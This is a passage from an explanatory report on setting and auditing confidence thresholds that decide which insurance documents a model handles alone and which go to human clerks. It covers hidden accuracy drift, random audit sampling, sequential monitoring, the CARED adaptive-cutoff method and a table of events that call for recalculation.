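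The insurer can apply this test to its own target. Suppose that in a bad spell the model's confidence is two points too high on every automated document. Keeping system accuracy at 95 percent then takes a threshold of about 0.891 and 353 reviews a day. The team can do 250 and needs 233 in normal times, so the bad spells can take up at most

(250 − 233) / (353 − 233) = 14 percent

of working days. Beyond that, the insurer has to hire, find a better model or accept a lower target.

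Wang and Rachev compared three policies in a simulation. The total cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with a threshold that adjusted only to the backlog, and 26.1 with one that adjusted to both backlog and reliability. The large gap between the fixed threshold and the other two is a poor guide to what an organisation would save, because the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left an average of 0.22 cases with the reviewers, which implies that it escalated under 3 percent of cases, although the five reviewers could have handled 60 percent. (The paper gives their capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers handling 1.2 each would complete 6.) The difference between the other two policies is more informative, since adjusting to reliability as well as backlog cut the total cost by only 3.5 percent but reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.7 to 2.5 percent.

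Reviewers in this model never make mistakes, and they work equally well however long the queue is. A bigger simplification is that the organisation always knows which regime it is in.

### Why drift can stay hidden

A threshold works only as long as a given confidence keeps the same meaning. Several ordinary changes can break that link.

A threshold can miss its error target more often when the mix of cases changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions to set a threshold for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The threshold was meant to keep errors on answered questions within 10 percent. The error rate exceeded that limit in 11 percent of trials when the mix stayed the same, and in 47 percent when half the questions were hard. Part of the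 increase came from defining difficulty by the model's own score, but with another model's score the figure was still 31 percent. Separate thresholds for the three groups reduced the figure to 2 percent. They protect against changes in the mix of known groups, but not against a kind of document nobody has labelled.

A change can also make a threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues moved a threshold from one set of exam questions to another, Llama 3.1 8B answered 29 percent of the new questions. With a threshold based on 500 labels from the new set, it answered 70 percent. With 25 new labels alone, it could answer none, because 25 labels are too few to prove that errors are below 10 percent.

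**A changed prompt.** In another of their tests, a new prompt that asked for reasoning raised the error rate on answered questions to 20.3 percent under the old threshold. Resetting the threshold lowered it to 6.7 percent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates one cause by keeping each model's answers fixed and changing only the text before them. The average token probability of those answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Their ranking by probability also changed, so rescaling the scores would not have restored the old queue.

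*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks. An update could raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. The new model's confidence best predicted which answers had got worse in multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. An insurer that updates its model can run both versions on its labelled sample and look at the documents where the new version is confidently wrong.

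Any of these changes can leave the number of reviews the same, because that number depends on the scores and not on whether the labels are right. For example, when Yu and colleagues moved their model to new rivers, its errors rose sharply, but Chow's rule escalated at most slightly more days than on the Columbia River, so nobody would have noticed the problem from the workload alone.

Suppose accuracy on the insurer's automated documents falls by two points, from 94.1 to 92.1 percent, because a hospital has introduced a quotation that looks like a receipt. The automated share is 0.767, so system accuracy drops by 0.767 × 2, or 1.5 points, to 93.5 percent. That is 15 more errors per thousand documents, which adds about $0.31 to the average cost per document if an error costs $20. If the model gives the new quotations a confidence of 0.97, they never reach a clerk, so the clerks still see 233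 documents a day and correct as many labels as before.

Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling, in which people label only the cases that the rule sends them. Saketos and colleagues show how it can prevent software that learns from its reviewers from correcting a mistake. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to go well, the software starts to accept answers at that level without review and receives no more labels that could correct the mistake. Their method avoids this by starting from a pessimistic estimate and accepting answers at a level only after enough reviews.

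The trap matters most when the confidence signal is poor. When one small model gave the same answer to a medical exam question 20 times out of 20, it was right only 79 percent of the time. An even smaller model was right 68 percent of the time. A rule that trusted this agreement without checking it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method. But all the methods in the study assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant, so a later fall in accuracy can go unnoticed at a level the software already trusts.

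### Auditing automated documents

The remedy is to have clerks review a random sample of the documents the model decided alone. If r is the share of automated documents in the audit, the running cost becomes

c_m + e·c_h + r·(1 − e)·c_h

Sampling 2 percent adds 0.02 × 0.767 × $2, or about $0.03, to the cost per document, raising it from $0.49 to $0.52. It also adds 15 reviews a day, which would raise the load to 248 and the average time to more than half a day if they joined the ordinary queue. But the insurer has already acted on the labels it audits, so the audits can wait until the clerks finish the escalated documents. On busy days the clerks should postpone audits rather than drop them, or the sample will leave out documents that arrive at busy times.

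The number of audits needed depends on how small a fall the insurer wants to detect. In the example the error rate on automated documents rises from 5.9 to 7.9 percent. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the sample size is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.059 × 0.941) + 0.842 × √(0.079 × 0.921)) / 0.02]²

or about 950. At 15 audits a day, that takes 62 working days, during which the fall causes some 950 extra errors and costs about $19,000. Auditing 10 percent would collect the same sample in 12 or 13 days and save about $15,000 of that. It would also cost $123 more a day, or roughly $31,000 a year. The higher rate therefore pays if the insurer expects a fall of this size more than about twice a year. It could also audit 10 percent for a few weeks after any known change and 2 percent the rest of the time.

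The 950 audits assume that the insurer knows the original error rate. If it has only an estimate from the roughly 1,530 automated documents in a labelled sample of 2,000, it needs about 2,150 audits to show that the rate has risen. Testing against the 5.9 percent that the target allows at this threshold is easier.

A second person should recheck every disagreement before it counts as an error, as with the labelled sample. If clerks are wrong on 2 percent of audited documents, they will disagree with an unchanged model on about 7.8 percent, which is almost exactly the rate the test is meant to detect.

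Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur in 46 percent of years. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the organisation checks. The test tracks the average error since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly if the model has a long good record, so the insurer might restart the test at intervals and allow each new run a smaller chance of a false alarm.

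People need to look at finished cases even when automated checks pass. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a language model system with 4,286 tests and 827 further checks, nearly all of which kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would, and the team made this a weekly half-hour routine. A language model that reviewed each day's output also found real faults, but it had bugs of its own and once reported that a complete text was cut off. This evidence comes from a single system, but an insurer can copy the routine at almost no cost by having a manager read a few dozen finished claims each week.

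### Resetting the rule after every batch

If an audit only raises an alarm, the insurer is left with an outdated threshold until someone calculates a new one. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (October 2026), Zhang, Huang and Jin present CARED, a method that uses each audit to adjust the rule directly. They built it for pathologists who label cell types in tissue images. The cells vary across a slide, so a rule set on one region can fail on the next.

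CARED handles the cells in batches of about 500:

1. The model gives every cell a score for each possible type. The software lists the types whose score reaches that type's current cutoff.
2. If the list has one entry, the software accepts it as the label. If the list is empty, it accepts the type with the highest score. If the list is longer, the cell waits for the pathologist, who gets the list as a set of candidates.
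3. The pathologist labels a random 10 percent of the batch, including cells that the software would have accepted.
4. The software adjusts the cutoffs before the next batch.

The adjustment works through a level for each type, which starts at the target miss rate, 0.10 in the main experiments. A level of 0.10 puts the cutoff at the score that 10 percent of recently audited cells of that type fall below. After each batch, the new level is

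old level + step size × (target × audited cells of that type − misses among them)

where a miss is a cell whose true type was not on its list. Suppose an audit includes 20 cells of one type. The target allows two misses, and the audit finds five. With a step size of 0.001, the level falls from 0.100 to 0.097. The cutoff drops slightly, the lists get longer and the software accepts fewer labels. If the audit finds fewer than two misses, the software becomes a little more lenient.

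Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the miss rate for each type approaches the target, both over all cells and over the cells outside the audit. Every wrong accepted label is a miss, so the rate of wrong accepted labels also stays within the target in the long run. Unlike the one-time guarantees described earlier, this one does not need new cases to resemble the labelled sample. It holds however the cells and the model change, as long as the audits are random, every type keeps appearing and the software fixes its lists before it draws the audit.

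Tests of CARED used about 315,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, with labels derived from gene activity in place of a pathologist's answers. On lung tissue, up to 70 percent of cells skipped expert review. That share varied greatly by cell type, and the software accepted almost no labels for the rare hormone-producing cells of the pancreas. In 200 repetitions on the pancreas data, rules calibrated once on ten batches had error rates spread widely around the 10 percent target, while CARED's stayed close to it. CARED also stayed near the target on 1,374 cells that a person had labelled in an order they chose, although that test included only about 137 audits.

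The guarantee doesn't cover any single batch, day or month, so a contract that requires 95 percent every month needs a stronger one. After a sudden change, CARED can make many errors before the audits move the cutoffs far enough, and it may make up for them only later. Another result in the paper limits the sum of the gaps between each batch's miss rate and the target, but the limit grows the more each new batch differs from the recently audited cells.

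The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all unaudited cells rather than of accepted ones. Suppose 10 percent of cells are audited, 70 percent skip review, and 10 percent of the unaudited cells have wrong labels. The wrong labels then make up 9 percent of all cells, so about 13 percent (9/70) of the accepted labels are wrong. An insurer with an error target for automated documents would have to set CARED's limit below that target.

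### When to calculate again

Neither a fixed audit nor CARED should be the first sign of a change that the insurer made itself. Some events call for a fresh calculation straight away:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or confidence signal | Rerun the labelled sample and reset the threshold before the change goes live |
| New document type, market or large client | Label a random sample of recent uploads, and review all the new documents until it is ready |
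| Audits show too many errors | Raise the threshold at once, find the cause, then label new documents |
| The escalated share for a week (5,000 documents) moves more than 1.2 points from its usual level | Look for a change in the uploads or the scores, and audit more |
| New clerks, screen or time limit | Test the clerks again on escalated documents |
| Escalations stay close to the team's capacity | Recalculate staffing, and compare its cost with that of a better model |
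| New price for model calls or reviews | Compare the models again; a threshold set by the target stays the same |
| New target or cost of an error | Recalculate the threshold from the existing labels |

A new model or prompt is the cheapest of these to handle, because the old labels still apply. When the documents have changed, the insurer has to buy new labels, and 2,000 labels at $2 each cost $4,000.
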